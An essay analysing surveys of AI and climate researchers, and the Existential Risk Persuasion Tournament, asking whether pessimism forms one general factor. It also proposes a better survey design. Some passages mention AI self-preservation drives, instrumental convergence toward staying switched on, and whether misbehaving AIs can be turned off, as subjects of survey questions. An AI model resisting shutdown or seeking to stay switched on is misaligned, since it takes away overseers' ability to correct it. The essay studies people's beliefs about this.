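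They also expected researchers who work on solutions to be more optimistic than those who study the impacts of climate change. The solutions group did put the chance of reaching 3°C lower, at 40% compared with 60%. But the groups did not clearly differ on peak warming, the date of net zero or the amount of carbon dioxide people will remove from the air in 2050. If work on solutions made people more optimistic in general, the difference should have appeared in all four forecasts.

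These comparisons use typical answers, so they can't show whether the same individuals were gloomy on every question. Wynes and colleagues published their anonymized data, so someone could calculate how answers correlate across people. But later net zero means more warming, so answers about the two should correlate even if everyone reasons well.

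## What surveys of AI researchers show

Heninger's only evidence about AI was a quick look at an existing survey and a graph from Twitter. He put little weight on either because the survey covered the wrong people and the graph covered only two questions. Other studies come closer to what he wanted, some by surveying safety researchers and others by asking more questions.

### Three pairs of questions

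The survey was the one AI Impacts ran in 2022 among machine learning researchers, few of whom work on safety. Heninger picked three pairs of questions from it at random and checked whether the answers went together:

- the chance that technological progress will be ten times faster two years after human-level AI arrives, and the year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance
- the chance that AI vastly smarter than people will exist within two years of human-level AI, and the chance of human-level AI within 20 years
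- the chance that people will lose control of human-level AI and go extinct as a result, and the chance of human-level AI within 10 years

The researchers' survey answers about AI risk "didn't look correlated" to Heninger, though he gives no coefficients. He couldn't decide whether the respondents were using several detailed models of the future or lacked even a simple one.

All three pairs include a question about timelines, and the first two compare timelines with takeoff speed. Kokotajlo thought there were good reasons why answers to these two questions should be heavily correlated. A general factor would also make them correlate, but for bad reasons. If neither kind of correlation was present, the respondents may have had no settled views, or may have held opposing views that canceled out.

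A spot check could also have missed a real correlation. AI Impacts assigned many of its questions to respondents at random, so only some people answered both questions in a pair. With 100 people, a correlation of 0.2 is barely distinguishable from chance and hard to see in a plot. Answers that people make up on the spot weaken the measured correlation. If half the variance in each answer is noise, a true correlation of 0.3 will show up as 0.15.

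### The graph from Twitter

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the graph and posted it in 2022. It placed well-known people according to their views on AI, with a warning that it was "wildly out-of-date and chock full of huge outrageous errors." Heninger saw some correlation between the two questions and a surprising split into two clusters. He wrote that the graph, if taken more seriously than it probably deserved, could be evidence for a general factor and for most people having a p(doom) close to 0 or 1.

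*A Richly Interactive AGI Alignment Chart*, which presents a later version that people could edit, describes the two questions as "AGI when?" and "AGI safe?" The second is close to p(doom), so Heninger's method would also produce a correlation.

The positions on the graph may also reflect the views of the person who drew it more than those of the people on it. The maker of the editable version based it partly on public predictions and partly on "crude guestimates," and agreed to change one person's position after a commenter questioned it. Bensinger seems to have placed at least some people himself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links for June*, the blogger Scott Alexander shared a copy that Michaël Trazzi had lightly edited and wrote that he endorsed his own position on it, which suggests he hadn't chosen it. Someone who thinks of a researcher as generally gloomy may guess both a high risk and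 an early date. That would be the halo effect as Thorndike originally described it, an error by the rater.

The two clusters don't match surveys of larger groups. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, only 9% of the machine learning researchers in the 2022 survey gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016, so at most a small minority could belong to a cluster near 1. People with extreme views may be more likely to become well known on Twitter, which could explain the mismatch.

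### Asking safety researchers

For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Bensinger contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, again far from both 0% and 100%.

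These were the right people to ask, but the two questions overlap heavily. The correlation is about 0.7 across the 19 pairs of answers that Bensinger quotes alongside people's comments. That is unsurprising, because too little safety research is one of the main reasons AI might not do what people intend. One respondent, who gave 20% and 90%, is more interesting. This person thought a major research effort was necessary but so were many other things, so research alone would rarely make the difference. Someone reporting only an overall level of doom would have had no reason to give such different numbers.

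Three years later, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported a larger survey of about 125 alignment researchers, recruited mostly through LessWrong. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the field on a five-point scale. Most did not expect AGI within five years, which is the less pessimistic answer, but respondents generally didn't think alignment research was on track to succeed. These results describe typical answers, so they don't show whether the people with the shortest timelines were also the most pessimistic about alignment.

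Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict what the community believed. Respondents wrongly expected their colleagues to think AGI was less than five years away and to see alignment and capabilities work as incompatible. If people in the field can misjudge its views, Heninger's "vague impression" that the field's answers correlate could be wrong too.

The anonymized data are public and include personality scores. The alignment researchers scored higher than the general population in neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and other negative emotions. If an overall level of doom comes from temperament, the more neurotic researchers should give more pessimistic answers to questions that have nothing else in common, and anyone can use the data to check this.

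### Field's two clusters

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked at correlations across people on more than two questions. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on common objections to AI safety in 42 interviews with AI experts.

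The table shortens the statements. Its last column gives the answer that fits a gloomier view of AI, where there is one.

| Statement | Share who agree | Academics' average | Safety researchers' average | Gloomier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 | Disagree |
| 2. Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 3.29 | 4.29 | Neither |
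| 3. Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 3.57 | Agree |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 | Disagree |
| 5. Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 | Disagree |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 | Disagree |
| 7. Advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 | Agree |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 2.14 | Unclear |
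| 9. Technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 | Agree |

Field then drew a network that linked two items if their correlation was at least 0.25 and had a p-value below 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a correlation that large less than 5% of the time. The network had two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree with statements 4, 5 and 6 and wanted AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to agree with statements 7 and 9.

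A single general factor could produce the two clusters. Statements 4, 5 and 6 are reassuring, while 7 and 9 are worrying. If one level of pessimism determined every answer, pessimists would reject the first three and accept the other two, and optimists would do the opposite. The correlations would then be positive within each set and negative between them. Read literally, Field's rule counts only positive correlations, so it would split this single scale into two clusters.

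A single scale is still not a general factor in Heninger's sense, because his test requires questions that aren't obviously connected. Several of Field's statements nearly restate each other. For example, if catastrophic risks are overstated, researchers have less reason to worry about them, and an AI without goals of its own can hardly have a drive to preserve itself. Consistent people will give correlated answers to such statements whatever their temperament. Field also chose the statements in the network because they had the strongest correlations, so the network makes the nine statements look more connected than they are.

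For the item labeled "timelines," Field asked when people should build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible," not when AGI would arrive. Anyone who thinks AGI is dangerous has an obvious reason to want it later. Support for geoengineering raised the same difficulty in the climate survey.

The statement about moral concern for AIs hardly correlated with the rest, so the other correlations probably don't come from respondents habitually agreeing with everything. This result is weaker evidence about doom, because an AI's welfare could matter whether or not the AI is dangerous. Field describes support for the statement as similar across professions, but safety researchers averaged a full point higher than academics.

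That difference rests on very few people. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They were gloomier than academics on all seven statements that have a gloomier answer. Even so small a group can add noticeably to the correlations. Suppose it was 8% of those who rated statements 5 and 6. It differed from everyone else by about 1.7 points on the first and 1.6 on the second, and the standard deviations (the typical spread of answers) were 1.19 and 1.32. The difference between the groups then contributes:

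(0.08 × 0.92 × 1.7 × 1.6) / (1.19 × 1.32) ≈ 0.13

This is about half the value required to link two statements. It could arise because worried people choose to work on safety, or because people who work on safety learn the same arguments.

Field's data give some support to the idea of shared reading. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Respondents who were more familiar with it were less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing this research, but it could also be that people who are already worried read more of it.

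To test whether reading changes people's views, Field gave each participant one of four short passages at random, then asked for the ratings again. Views barely changed, even among those who read a vivid account of rapid AI progress. But the reading took only a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence about how years in a field might affect someone's views.

### Doom in other fields

Heninger also wondered whether people who are pessimistic about one field are pessimistic about others. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended less than a month before his post appeared, had collected forecasts that could be used to test this. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions. About half were experts on such risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a strong record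 on short-range predictions.

Heninger asked whether separate AI-risk estimates move together, and they appear to. Forecasts of risk were "highly correlated across topics," according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. The announcement doesn't include the size of the correlation. Still, this is better evidence for a general factor than anything in Field's survey, because the topics differ more from one another.

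Such a correlation also has ordinary explanations. Someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly should worry more about all three dangers. AI might also help someone make a pathogen, which connects two of the dangers directly.

People may also put different numbers on the same small risk, with one person writing 1% for "extremely unlikely" and another writing 0.001%. In a survey of the public by the same researchers, asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants. But even modest differences of this kind would make forecasts correlate across topics among people who are equally pessimistic.

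The differences between superforecasters and experts are harder to interpret. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median expert gave 20%. In percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. In relative terms, the gaps look more similar. AI experts put extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. This could reflect a general difference in outlook, but the AI experts and nuclear experts were mostly different people, and each group may have chosen its field because it found that danger worrying.

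Other results from the tournament count against a strong general factor. One commenter quotes the full report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the forecasters most and least concerned about AI. If an overall sense of doom determined every answer, the two groups should have disagreed about the near future too. That sense of doom might have more influence on distant questions, where there is less evidence and nobody will check the answer soon.

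For a follow-up called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, and had them argue for eight weeks. At the end, the concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Yet the two groups gave almost the same chance of powerful AI by 2100, at 88% and 90%. Their estimates that AI would have very bad effects at some point in the next thousand years were also fairly close, at 40% and 30%.

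A single scale of pessimism doesn't predict this pattern well. The skeptics were not much more hopeful about AI in the very long run, but they expected slower change. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The agreement about powerful AI by 2100 is only weak evidence of similar timelines, since people with quite different timelines can all give an event a 90% chance by a date that far away. The organizers chose participants for their disagreement about risk, so the group's answers can't show how strongly opinions correlate across the field.

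By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that accuracy on these questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. So the more pessimistic participants were not generally worse at near-term forecasting, as they might have been if pessimism had distorted all their answers. But the correlation could also be zero if very pessimistic and very optimistic participants made equally large errors in opposite directions.

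### Designing a better survey

A survey that could settle whether separate AI-risk estimates move together would ask for numbers, such as the chance of AGI by 2035. A statement like "AGI is too far away to worry about" combines a forecast with a judgment about priorities, so two people who both expect AGI in 2050 could answer it differently. Since some people never give estimates below 1%, the analysis should compare ranks or odds, so that a few high percentages don't dominate the result.

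The questions also need to have as little in common as possible, so timelines and takeoff speed are a poor pair. Korzekwa's beliefs about warning shots and determined AGI builders are better candidates, especially alongside technical questions about training. Including a few unlikely events that are good or harmless would help with the small-numbers problem, because someone who gives high figures for those too probably just gives high probabilities in general.

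Before seeing any answers, the researchers should write down the correlation they expect between each pair of answers, because otherwise they could explain any result afterward. They might predict 0.4 for timelines and takeoff speed, and less than 0.1 for the computation AGI needs and governments' reaction to a warning shot. It would also help to ask respondents whether learning the answer to one question would change their answer to another. If most of them say it would not, but the two answers still correlate across the group, the respondents should explain why. There might be a good explanation, such as an assumption that each person takes for granted but the group disagrees about.

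An experiment could partly avoid this difficulty. Researchers could give a random half of the respondents convincing good news on one question, such as evidence that governments can enforce limits on training, and then ask everyone how hard it will be to make an AGI corrigible. If that half expects corrigibility to be easier than the other half does, a general factor is a likely reason. The news would have to be more convincing than a short reading, since Field's passages hardly changed anyone's mind.

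Finally, a survey needs almost 200 safety researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 at the 5% significance level. With Bensinger's 44 respondents, an observed correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. Berg and colleagues recruited about 125 alignment researchers with little more than a LessWrong post and an offer to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response, so 200 should be possible.
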